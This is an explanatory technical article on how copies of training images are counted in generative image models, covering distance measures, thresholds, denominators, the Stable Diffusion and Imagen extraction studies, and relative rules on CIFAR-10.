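# Memorization ratios in generative image models: how copies of training images are counted and what the count misses

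## What a memorization ratio counts

An image generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of existing pictures, called training images, to produce new ones. Sometimes it produces an exact or nearly exact copy of a training image, which researchers call memorization. They usually report it as a memorization ratio, the share of generated images that a stated rule counts as copies of training images. Most of the measurements concern diffusion models, the type of network behind Stable Diffusion, Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

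### How a diffusion model makes a picture

In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a process that gradually turns an image into noise and a reverse process, which the network has to learn, that turns noise back into an image. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) call the models "nothing more than image denoisers" in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

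At each training step the software picks a clean image $x$, a noise level $t$ and a random pattern of noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

At the lowest noise level, the mixture $z_t$ is almost the clean image, and at the highest it is close to pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts the noise. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

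Generation starts from random noise with no image underneath. The network predicts the noise, the software removes a little of it, and the network runs again on the result. After many passes a picture remains. Different starting noise usually leads to a different picture. Some models also take a class label (such as "dog") or a text prompt, which steers the denoising toward a particular kind of image.

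### Why theory predicts copying

The training task has an exact best solution, and that solution is a copying machine. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, work with an equivalent form of the task. Their network outputs the score, which is the noise rescaled and with its sign flipped ($-\epsilon/\sigma_t$), so that it points from the noisy image back toward clean ones. For a training set of $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the function with the lowest possible training error is

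$$s^*(z_t,t)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\frac{\alpha_t x_n - z_t}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad w_n=\frac{\exp\left(-\|\alpha_t x_n-z_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\|\alpha_t x_m-z_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

The weights $w_n$ add up to one, and an image gets a large weight if it lies close to the noisy image after scaling.

The formula can be read as a guess at which training image a noisy image came from. Any training image could have produced the noisy image, given the right pattern of noise. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source. An optimal denoiser therefore always outputs a blend of training images.

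Under heavy noise, many training images share the weight, but as the noise shrinks, the weight concentrates on one of them. If two training images have squared distances of 1 and 2 from the noisy image, the nearer one gets 62% of the weight at $\sigma_t^2 = 1$. At $\sigma_t^2 = 0.01$, its weight is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the other's. In the limit, the last denoising step returns the nearest training image. Gu and colleagues derive this both for deterministic generation and for generation that adds fresh noise during sampling.

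So a network that did its training task perfectly could never produce a new picture. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a network can fit every training example and still do well on new ones. Real diffusion models fall short of the optimum, perhaps because the network cannot represent it, as Gu and colleagues note, or because the optimization gets stuck elsewhere. Marion and Wu put most weight on early stopping. The training time at which copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, so training on a large collection ends long before that point. They regard why large models mostly avoid memorization as largely settled. How much a particular model still copies has to be measured.

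Copies have to be counted directly because the usual scores of image quality do little to reveal them. The best known, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. Marion and Wu computed it for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, once against the training images and once against images from the same source that the models never saw. The two scores stayed almost the same even as the models went from producing novel pictures to producing copies. Gu and colleagues found that the score tends to improve as memorization rises.

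### Five choices behind the count

Every memorization ratio depends on a measure of distance between images, a threshold on that distance, the set of images searched, how samples are drawn, and the number the count is divided by.

The plainest distance is the pixel distance, which compares two images value by value:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in each image. If the values run from 0 to 1, so does the distance. The training image closest to a sample is its nearest neighbour. Pixel distance works well for exact copies but badly for altered ones, because a copy rotated by a few degrees can be far from its original. It also gives unrelated images a small distance if both are mostly plain background, as Nasr and colleagues found with gray backgrounds.

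The main alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that images the network treats as alike get similar lists. Small rotations or changes of contrast matter much less in this comparison, but the result depends on what the network has learned to treat as alike. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) advise using SSCD, a widely used copy-detection network, only on images that resemble its own training data. They also distinguish pixel-level memorization, the near-identical reproduction of a whole image, from reconstructive memorization, the reproduction of a particular object or person in an otherwise different picture. Neither has a precise mathematical definition, so what counts as memorization in a given paper depends partly on the distance measure it uses.

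A distance threshold determines whether a sample counts as a copy. The rule can count a sample that is not a copy (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Loosening the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and no setting eliminates both unless the distance separates copies from non-copies perfectly.

One way to set the threshold is to use held-out images. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on medical scans and compared embeddings by their correlation. For each training scan they found the most similar held-out scan, and they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those similarities. A generated image above the threshold is more like a training scan than an unrelated patient's scan normally is. They labelled 100 pairs by hand for each model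 they checked. On chest X-rays, the rule caught 83.3% of the copies and correctly passed 94.2% of the non-copies. Because it wrongly flagged the other 5.8%, a model with few real copies would still show a ratio of several percent.

A copy is counted only if its original is among the images searched, so a partial search can miss copies. Large training sets often force some compromise. Stable Diffusion's had 160 million images, and when Nasr and colleagues looked for duplicates, they judged it infeasible to compare all pairs pixel by pixel, so they compared embeddings of 512 numbers each. Duplicates in the searched set can also hide copies when the rule is relative. Gu and colleagues count a sample if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, and a copy of a duplicated image can fail this test because its two nearest images are about equally far away.

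The memorization ratio can depend heavily on how the samples are drawn. For a model that takes class labels, Gu and colleagues show that the sum in the optimal solution runs only over training images with the requested label. If every image has its own label, the optimal model reproduces the one image with that label. When they trained on all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, the ratio stayed at zero without labels but passed 65% when each image had a unique label. Text prompts raise a similar issue, since an attacker who enters the captions of training images is running a different test from someone who samples ordinary users' requests.

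Even without prompts, drawing each sample once from pure noise can miss images the model can reproduce. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, repeatedly added some noise to a generated sample and denoised it again. For one model trained on celebrity faces, 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies. After 500 of these cycles with the same network, the share was above 30%.

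### Dividing by samples or by training images

The choice of denominator causes the most confusion, partly because the literature uses the word "memorized" for both common choices. The memorization ratio is the number of copies divided by the number of samples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) defines its fraction of copies this way. Training-set coverage is the share of distinct training images that at least one sample copies. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), a study of synthetic brain scans, measures coverage and requires far more samples than there are training images.

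Suppose a model is trained on ten images and produces 100 samples. Forty of the samples copy image A, ten copy image B, and the other fifty copy nothing. The memorization ratio is the share of samples that are copies, which is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The training-set coverage is the share of training images that were copied, which is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

The memorization ratio estimates a fixed probability for a given model, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more stable. If the true probability is 50%, the typical error is 5 percentage points with 100 samples and half a point with 10,000. Gu and colleagues checked this on real models by resampling from 50,000 generated images, and found that the ratio barely varied once they used more than 10,000.

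Coverage can only stay where it is or rise. Say the model also copies image C, but only once in 500 samples on average. The chance of seeing C at least once in 100 samples is $1-(1-0.002)^{100}$, about 18%. In 2,000 samples it is about 98%. Coverage will then almost certainly have gone from 20% to 30%, while the expected memorization ratio is 50.2%, hardly different from before. In general, if the model copies training image $i$ with probability $p_i$ per sample, the expected coverage after $M$ samples is

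$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^M\right]$$

A coverage figure means little without the number of samples used to measure it. If each sample copies at most one image, 10,000 samples from a model trained on 160 million images cannot show coverage above about 0.006%.

Dar and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They drew different numbers of samples from a model trained on 1,000 brain scans and another trained on 10,000 chest X-rays. They also ran the coverage count against scans outside the training data, where every match is a false positive.

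| Training set | Samples drawn | Memorization ratio | Training-set coverage | False coverage on scans outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 500 | 48.8% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Brain scans | 1,000 | 49.4% | 31.5% | 2.2% |
| Brain scans | 2,000 | 49.5% | 49.7% | 4.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5,000 | 54.0% | 21.0% | 3.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 54.7% | 32.7% | 5.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 20,000 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 9.5% |

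The memorization ratio hardly changed, but coverage more than doubled. Some of that rise is spurious, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include one that resembles a given scan by chance. But false matches on the brain scans grew by only 3.4 percentage points while coverage grew by 28.9, so most of the increase is probably real.

Some recent work avoids the problem by reporting both figures. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives statistics per sample and per training image from 4,000 samples. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, review two scores by Chen and colleagues that make the same distinction. One averages the share of copies among the samples over several thresholds, and the other measures how many distinct training images the samples recover.

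### Which count for which purpose

People count copies because of privacy, because of copyright, and because they want to know whether a model generalizes. These call for different counts.

A hospital that plans to publish synthetic scans needs to know how many of its patients appear in them. Forty copies of one patient's scan expose one patient, so the relevant figure is coverage, computed for the number of scans the hospital will release. The distance should also stay small under changes that leave a patient recognizable. Scardace and colleagues count a rotated or noisy copy of a brain scan because the anatomy can still identify the person. A strict pixel rule would be too narrow. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own definition, which they deliberately made conservative. They did not count a fully recognizable picture of Barack Obama that Stable Diffusion could produce,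 because it was not close to any single training image.

In a copyright dispute, the owner of a picture can learn almost nothing about that picture from an average over all samples. The useful test is extraction, which means trying to get the model to output a near-exact copy of a training image. One success shows that the model can do it. The memorization ratio is the right figure for a company that wants to know how often its customers receive copies, provided the prompts resemble what customers type.

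The memorization ratio also needs a baseline when it is used to study generalization. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) compares the expected ratio with how often the same rule would flag samples from an average over models trained on different datasets. Only the excess over this baseline is specific to the training set. The baseline can be large if there are few possible images. If a training set holds 60% of all valid combinations of some parts, a model that samples fairly from all of them will match the training set 60% of the time without having memorized anything. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* accounts for this by treating the output as a mixture of fair sampling and memorization, and solving for the memorized share.

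## Near-exact copies extracted from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues (usually cited as Carlini et al.) made the first large count of copies from text-to-image models, searching Stable Diffusion and Imagen with a fixed pixel threshold. They found about a hundred training images that Stable Diffusion could reproduce almost exactly. The percentage calculated from that count varies widely with the choice of denominator.

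### Extraction and eidetic memorization

In research on language models, a text counts as memorized if someone can get the model to output it word for word. Exact equality is too strict for high-resolution images, so Nasr and colleagues allow a small distance. A training image $x$ is extractable from a model $f_\theta$ at distance $\delta$ if there is an efficient algorithm $A$ that does not receive $x$ as input and whose output $\hat{x}=A(f_\theta)$ satisfies

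$$\ell(x,\hat{x})\le\delta$$

Here $\ell$ can be any distance between images. The algorithm must not receive the image as input, because it could then simply return it, and every image would count as extractable. But it may use the image's caption, and in these experiments it did. The paper therefore presents the attack mainly as a way to measure the worst case, in which someone already knows the captions.

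An image can be extractable regardless of how often it occurs in the training data, so a logo from thousands of web pages and a private photograph posted once could both qualify. The definition of eidetic memorization adds a number $k$ to separate such cases. An image is $(k,\ell,\delta)$-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and at most $k$ training images, including the image itself, lie within $\delta$ of it. The claim is stronger when $k$ is smaller. At $k=1$ the model has reproduced a picture that occurs only once, which is the most serious case for privacy. At a large $k$ copying is less surprising, but it can still matter if the duplicated picture is under copyright.

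### Searching 175 million samples

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million parameters. Trying the caption of every training image would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers used only the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates, which are much more likely to be memorized. They generated 500 samples from each caption, 175 million in all. To make this feasible, they used a sampler with fewer, larger denoising steps, which was about ten times faster but produced somewhat worse images.

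They then picked out likely copies without looking at the training images. If many of a prompt's 500 samples show nearly the same picture despite different starting noise, the model is probably reproducing a memorized image. They linked every pair of similar samples and looked for cliques, groups in which every sample is linked to every other. A prompt became a candidate if its largest clique had at least ten samples, a threshold they tuned by hand to keep false positives acceptable.

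Because of the false matches between gray backgrounds, the authors replaced ordinary pixel distance with a tiled distance at this step. They cut each image of 512 × 512 pixels into 16 tiles of 128 × 128, measured the pixel distance for each pair of corresponding tiles, and kept the largest value:

$$\ell_{\text{tiled}}(a,b)=\max_{j=1,\dots,16}\ell_2\left(a^{(j)},b^{(j)}\right)$$

Suppose two samples match exactly in 15 background tiles and differ by 0.4 in the sixteenth, which contains the object. Their ordinary pixel distance is $\sqrt{0.4^2/16}=0.1$, small enough to suggest a near-copy, but their tiled distance is 0.4, which is too large to suggest one.

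The tiled distance served only to find candidates. A candidate counted as a copy if its ordinary pixel distance to the original was within 0.15. For scale, saving an image as a JPEG at quality level 50 changes it by 0.02 on average. The paper's best-known example, a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, had a distance of 0.031.

Nasr and colleagues found 94 images within a distance of 0.15 and confirmed by eye that all were near-copies. They also looked through the 1,000 top-ranked samples, starting with those from the tightest cliques, and found 13 more near-copies with distances above 0.15. The conference version gives the total as 107. The first preprint gives the same 94 and 13 but a total of 109, apparently an arithmetic slip. The wrong total still appears in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) and *Cyclic Denoising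 Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026).

### What the threshold leaves out

The fixed threshold flagged 94 images with no false positives, but it missed 13 of the 107 known near-copies (12%). The true number of misses is probably higher, because the search looked only for cliques, groups of at least ten similar images among a prompt's 500 samples. A copy that appears in 1% of samples will appear about five times in 500, and has only about a 3% chance of appearing ten or more times. Using the same version of Stable Diffusion, Yarkoni and colleagues found copies that appeared fewer than ten times, including some that appeared only once.

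Stable Diffusion was trained on a random square crop of each non-square image, so a faithful copy may be shifted relative to the original file. A proper comparison has to try every alignment. Nasr and colleagues also expect that a distance measure closer to human perception would find more copies.

The definition deliberately excludes other images, such as the portrait of Barack Obama, which lies more than 0.3 (twice the threshold) from each of its four nearest training images. The paper calls its definition of memorization "very restricted" and notes that researchers and lawyers disagree about whether copying of this kind means that a network "contains" its training data.

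Most of the 94 extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates among the 160 million training images, this time counted at $\delta=0.1$. The experiment therefore shows eidetic memorization mainly at a large $k$, and it could hardly have shown it at a small $k$ because the search started from duplicated images. Even so, 100 copies are less than one in a million of the training images. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use.

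### What 94 is a share of

Dividing the 94 images by the number of prompts, samples and training images gives

$$\frac{94}{350{,}000}\approx 0.027\%,\qquad \frac{94}{175{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.000054\%,\qquad \frac{94}{160{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.000059\%$$

The per-prompt figure measures how often the caption of a heavily duplicated image leads to a copy. It is about 500 times the other two figures, which are close to each other only because the number of samples happened to be close to the number of training images.

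Dividing 94 by the number of samples does not give the memorization ratio, because 94 is the number of distinct images, not the number of samples that are copies. Each image came with a clique of at least ten samples, so at least 940 samples were copies. If each image came from a single prompt, at most 47,000 were. The memorization ratio from these images alone would then lie between about 0.0005% and 0.027%.

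Dividing the number of extracted pictures by the number of training images gives only a lower bound on training-set coverage, because the extraction used captions for just 0.2% of the training set. The figure also depends on how near-duplicates are counted. If each of the 94 pictures occurs 100 times in the training set, the samples match 9,400 training images, and coverage is 0.006%.

### The comparison with Imagen

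Imagen is a Google model with 2 billion parameters that was not public at the time. To save computation, Nasr and colleagues tried only the captions of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images, again with 500 samples each. They extracted 23 of the images, a rate of 2.3%, which at face value is about 86 times Stable Diffusion's 0.027%. They call Imagen's rate significantly higher and conclude that memorization depends heavily on model size, training time and the size of the training set.

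The lists of captions are too different for that comparison. Stable Diffusion's list covered the 350,000 most-duplicated images, while Imagen's covered only the top 1,000. Copying is concentrated among heavily duplicated images, so a longer list lowers the rate. On a list as short as Imagen's, Stable Diffusion's rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of its 94 copies came from its top 1,000 captions, to 9.4%, about four times Imagen's, if all of them did. The two rates would be equal if 23 did.

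A later experiment by Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *MGE*, allows a fairer comparison. They took the captions of the 500 most-duplicated images in LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, and drew 500 samples for each from Stable Diffusion v1.5. Ordinary sampling produced copies of five or seven distinct training images, depending on the sampler. Version 1.5 is a reasonable stand-in for 1.4 because it continues the earlier version's training on the same data. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) compares the two versions and reports that a fixed similarity rule flagged 39 memorized images in one and 40 in the other, with 36 in common.

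| Model and study | Prompts | Samples | Distinct images copied | Images per prompt | Images per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 | 175,000,000 | 94 | 0.027% | 0.000054% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, Mei and colleagues, ordinary sampling | 500 | 250,000 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.0028% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, Mei and colleagues, guided sampling | 500 | 250,000 | 27 | 5.4% | 0.0108% |
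| Imagen, Nasr and colleagues | 1,000 | 500,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.0046% |

When both models are tested on a short list of captions with ordinary sampling, the gap shrinks from 86-fold to less than twofold, and with counts this small it could be chance. The comparison is still imperfect, because the training sets may contain different amounts of duplication and because Mei and colleagues also compared every sample with the training images their 500 captions came from, which can catch copies that cliques miss. Even so, the comparison removes most of the evidence that Imagen copies duplicated images more readily than Stable Diffusion does.

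Under ordinary sampling, two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion differ about 50-fold in the number of training images extracted per sample. The difference probably comes mainly from the captions rather than the models, since one search used 500 captions and the other 350,000. Mei and colleagues also guided each sample toward pictures that the model denoises unusually well, which is a sign that they were in the training set. With the same captions and number of samples, guided sampling recovered 27 images, compared with seven under ordinary sampling. A count from ordinary sampling is therefore a lower bound on what the model can reproduce.

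### Pictures that occur only once

Nasr and colleagues also looked for memorization at a small $k$. They expected unusual images to be the most exposed, so they scored every training image by its average embedding distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours in the training set and tried to extract those with the highest scores. Imagen reproduced three of its 500 most unusual images, and none of the three had a duplicate, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images.

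"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" concludes that Imagen is less private than Stable Diffusion on both duplicated and unduplicated images. The paper suggests this is because Imagen has a larger capacity and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset. The models differ in all three ways at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects.

The ranking of the two models is less certain than 3 in 500 against 0 in 10,000 suggests, because Stable Diffusion's list again runs much further down, and most of its 10,000 images are less extreme than its top 500. Comparing only the top 500 for each model gives three copies for Imagen and none for Stable Diffusion. If both models were equally prone to copying such images, all three copies would still come from Imagen one time in eight. The three copies do establish that a large model can reproduce a picture that occurs only once in its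 training data, but they are too few to show much about how common this is.

### Counts since 2025

Some later studies report much larger numbers or rates, often because they count something else. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recovered 698 training images with only 5,000 generations from VAR-d30, a model that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Two other models of this type, RAR-XXL and MAR-H, yielded 36 and 5 images. The team counted a sample if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75, a stricter threshold than the more common 0.5. The same procedure did not reproduce any held-out images, so false matches are unlikely to explain the result.

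The 14% is a success rate on the 5,000 candidates that looked most likely to be memorized. The researchers used the training images to choose these candidates, then gave the model the beginning of each image to complete. This falls outside the definition of extraction, in which the algorithm may not receive the image. Nasr and colleagues call recovering an image from part of it "data reconstruction" and rank it as a weaker attack.

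Nasr and colleagues found 94 copies in 175 million samples of Stable Diffusion, or 107 including those found by eye. Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their own 698 images with "just 50" from Stable Diffusion, which is only the number that Nasr and colleagues could identify from the cliques without any false positives.

Yarkoni and colleagues used everyday product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts", instead of training captions. They tried 108 phrases, each combined with a few simple descriptions. From 11,400 samples they identified 67 templates, meaning product pictures whose layout recurs while the printed design changes. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template. The paper compares these 67 templates from 108 phrases with another attack's 109 images from 350,000 captions, but the units differ because a sample can reproduce a template without being a near-exact copy of any one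 training image.

Their study is more useful as evidence about ordinary prompts. One of the phrases appeared in 818 of 1.8 million public Stable Diffusion prompts (0.05%) and in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts (0.18%). They selected 35 short prompts from these matches and ran them on Stable Diffusion, and 15 produced a template copy. So people do type prompts that lead to copying, but 15 out of 35 doesn't estimate how often, because the prompts were selected from those containing phrases already suspected of causing it. They also found some template copying in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, though less than in older models, but they give only examples and no rate.

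Work on extraction without captions has also made it more common to divide the number of distinct images copied by the number of samples. Mei and colleagues call the result the attack success rate. *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extracts images from models that take no prompts, reports a version of it alongside a score for the share of samples that are copies. The measure's weakness is that it tends to fall as the search goes on, because a repeated copy adds to the samples but not to the distinct images. On a small model trained on CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues found 26 distinct images in 16,384 samples, a rate of 0.159%. In 131,072 samples they found 141 distinct images, but the rate fell to 0.107%.

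A small training set can make the percentage large. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, studied models that people had fine-tuned on a few images to capture a style or an object. They recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most cases. If someone fine-tunes a model on ten pictures, 20% is two pictures. The risk to the owner of those pictures is real, but the percentage covers only the fine-tuning set, not the millions of images used to train the original model.

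Sharma and Martiniani searched for copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4 without prompts or training images. Like Verma and colleagues, they repeatedly added noise to an image and denoised it, for 10,000 cycles. Their runs often settled on one picture for a long time. One stayed for more than 2,000 cycles on a living room with a yellow chair, a scene that online shops reuse to display different artworks. They checked these pictures by reverse image search, which shows that a picture is on the web but not that it was in the training set. The evidence is stronger for two of the room scenes, which earlier researchers had traced to duplicated training images.

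The paper gives examples but no total. A memorization ratio would mean little here, because successive images in a run are not independent, and a run that stays on one picture for a long time can supply thousands of copies. But the length of the stay may help to distinguish a stored picture from a recognizable subject. In one test, runs were given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" until they settled on her portrait, then continued without the prompt. Four of the five runs kept the same portrait for all 1,000 further cycles. The prompt "Abbey Road album cover" produced a recognizable version of the scene that kept changing and never matched the actual cover. The scene disappeared within a few cycles after that prompt was removed. The Obama portrait might behave the same way, but only a handful of prompts were tested.

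## CIFAR-10: comparing the nearest training image with the others

Nasr and colleagues found copies in Stable Diffusion with a fixed threshold on pixel distance, but this method fails on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels). When they tried a threshold of 0.05, a third of the one they had used for Stable Diffusion, nearly all the samples that passed were blue skies or green landscapes. Researchers usually use a relative rule instead, comparing a sample's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to other training images. Relative rules are good at excluding the blue skies, but the most common one cannot count copies of duplicated training images, and samples pass it more easily when the original has no close neighbours.

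### Why a fixed threshold fails

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and drew 65,536 samples from each. The models took no labels or prompts, so nothing indicated which training image a sample might copy. The researchers therefore compared each of the roughly one million samples with the whole training set, or tens of billions of pairs. Among that many pairs, very small distances can arise by chance.

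Plain pictures produce most of the chance matches. If one clear sky is uniformly brighter than another by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel distance between them is only 0.04, although they are different photographs. A copy of a detailed picture can easily be further from its original, because small errors at many edges add up.

The paper illustrates this with two samples. One, a sky, was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other sky pictures were about as close. The other was 0.07 from its nearest training image, while almost all the rest were more than 0.2 away. Only the second was a copy, but any fixed threshold that includes it also includes the sky. Nasr and colleagues also tried embeddings and a standard measure of structural similarity, and found that neither reliably identified copies on CIFAR-10.

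### The adaptive distance

Their solution was to divide the distance to the nearest training image by a typical distance to the images around it:

$$\ell_{\text{adaptive}}(\hat{x},x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the sample, $x$ is a training image, and $S$ contains the $n$ training images closest to the sample. Nasr and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=50$. With these values, a score below 1 means the nearest training image is less than half as far from the sample as the 50 closest are on average. The sky image does not score below 1 because its 50 closest training images are all about equally far away.

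The search found 1,280 distinct training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. Other settings, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and $n$ between 10 and 100, changed the count by less than 30%, which puts it between about 900 and 1,660. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, and the researchers counted each duplicated picture only once.

The 2.5% is the training-set coverage of 16 models combined. Each of the 1,280 images was copied by at least one model, so the average model copied at least 80, or 0.3% of its own 25,000 training images. If each image was in the training sets of eight models and all eight copied it, the average would be 640, or 2.6%. The actual average lies between these figures. The memorization ratio was at least 0.12%, because the million samples must include at least one copy of each of the 1,280 images.

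The design would also allow a direct check for false matches. Each model was trained on only half of CIFAR-10, so it cannot have copied an image from the other half unless the training half contained a duplicate. Nasr and colleagues give the total without a false-match rate.

Membership inference is a different test, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training set. On CIFAR-10 models that take class labels, a version based on how well the model denoises an image recognized 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Most training images therefore leave a detectable trace in a model, even though far fewer turn up as copies among its samples.

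### The one-third rule

The most widely used relative rule needs only two distances. Let $d_1$ be the distance from a sample to its nearest training image and $d_2$ the distance to the second nearest. The sample counts as a copy if

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2}<\frac{1}{3}$$

The rule comes from a workshop paper by Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023), *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*, which argues that generalization and memorization are mutually exclusive in diffusion models. Gu and colleagues adopted it to track how copying varies with training-set size and training time, and it was still in use in late 2026. Verma and colleagues used it to count copies in their experiments on repeated noising and denoising. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, used it to classify samples from a model trained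 on 4,096 celebrity portraits as memorized or not.

The one-third rule and the adaptive distance can disagree. Take a sample that lies 0.07 from its nearest training image and 0.2 from all the others, much like the real copy in the paper's illustration. Its ratio is 0.07/0.2 = 0.35, so the one-third rule narrowly rejects it. For the adaptive distance, the average over the 50 closest images is

$$\frac{0.07+49\times0.2}{50}\approx0.197$$

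Half of that is 0.099, so the score is 0.07/0.099 ≈ 0.71 and the sample passes. When all the other images are equally far away, a sample passes under the adaptive distance with a ratio of up to about 0.495.

At these settings, any sample that passes the one-third rule also passes the adaptive one. If the second nearest image is more than three times as far away as the nearest, so are the other 48, and the average distance of all 50 is at least 2.96 times the nearest distance. Half of that average is still at least 1.48 times the nearest distance. On the same million samples, the one-third rule could therefore have found at most the same 1,280 images, and probably fewer.

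### The region that counts as a copy

The one-third rule draws a definite boundary around each training image. Put the training image at the origin, and let its closest competitor, the nearest other training image, lie at distance $D$ in the direction of the unit vector $u$. A sample at $x$ passes if

$$\|x\|<\tfrac{1}{3}\|x-Du\|$$

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

$$8\|x\|^2+2D\,(x\cdot u)<D^2$$

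and completing the square gives

$$\left\|x+\tfrac{D}{8}u\right\|<\tfrac{3D}{8}$$

The accepted region is a ball of radius $3D/8$, centred $D/8$ from the training image on the side away from the competitor. A sample is accepted within $D/4$ of the training image if it is displaced straight towards the competitor, within $D/2$ if it is displaced directly away, and within $D/\sqrt{8}$ (about $0.354D$) if it is displaced at right angles.

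Every other training image defines a ball in the same way, and a sample must lie inside all of them to pass. Since none of these images is closer than $D$, a sample within $D/4$ of the training image always passes, and one more than $D/2$ away never does.

The right-angle limit is the most useful of the three for random errors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random error spread over all of them has about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of its length in any given direction, so almost all of the error is at right angles to the direction of the competitor. Errors that mix in some of the competitor's content point towards it, so the limit for them is tighter.

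Suppose a model reproduces two training images equally well, each with a random error of 0.05. The first image's closest competitor is at a distance of 0.3, which puts the error limit at about 0.106, so the copy counts. The second image's closest competitor is at 0.1, which lowers the limit to about 0.035, so the copy does not count. Adding training images can only bring the closest competitor nearer, so a copy of fixed quality may count with a small training set but not with a large one.

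This also weakens the usual argument for the value of one third, which is that it agrees with human judgement. A person compares only the sample and its original, but the rule's result also depends on a third image. Adding or removing that image can change the result even though the pair stays the same. Agreement with human judgement on one dataset therefore does not guarantee agreement on another whose images are closer together or farther apart.

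### Duplicated images

If a training image has an exact duplicate, $D$ is zero and the accepted region disappears. Any sample is equally far from both duplicates, so its ratio is 1 and it fails the test, however closely it matches them.

When a training image has a near-duplicate in the training set, the region where a sample counts as a copy of either one may be too small to matter. For example, if the set contains both an original and a JPEG version that differs from it by 0.02, a sample with random errors counts only if it comes within 0.007 of one of them, about a third of the difference between the two.

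Missing duplicates is a serious problem because models copy duplicated images most. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), researchers added test images to a training set in varying numbers of copies and looked for them among the samples. Images present up to four times appeared at most 0.25 times per 100,000 samples. Those present eight times appeared between 1.3 and 13.6 times, depending on where the images came from. With 16 or more copies, the model generated every added image. The one-third rule would have missed nearly all of these reproductions if applied to a training set that still contained the copies.

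The problem also occurs in data that has not been artificially duplicated. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, note that memorized samples are typically either far from other training images or repeated in the dataset. Copies of isolated images easily pass the one-third rule, but copies of exactly repeated images cannot pass it.

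The adaptive distance tolerates moderate duplication because it averages over 50 images. Take the sample at 0.07 again, with unrelated images at 0.2, but let the training set contain $m$ identical versions of the original. The sample passes if

$$0.07<\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.07m+0.2(50-m)}{50}$$

which holds up to $m=23$. A more exact copy would pass with even more duplicates. Once an image occurs 50 times, however, all 50 closest images are the same picture and the test fails completely.

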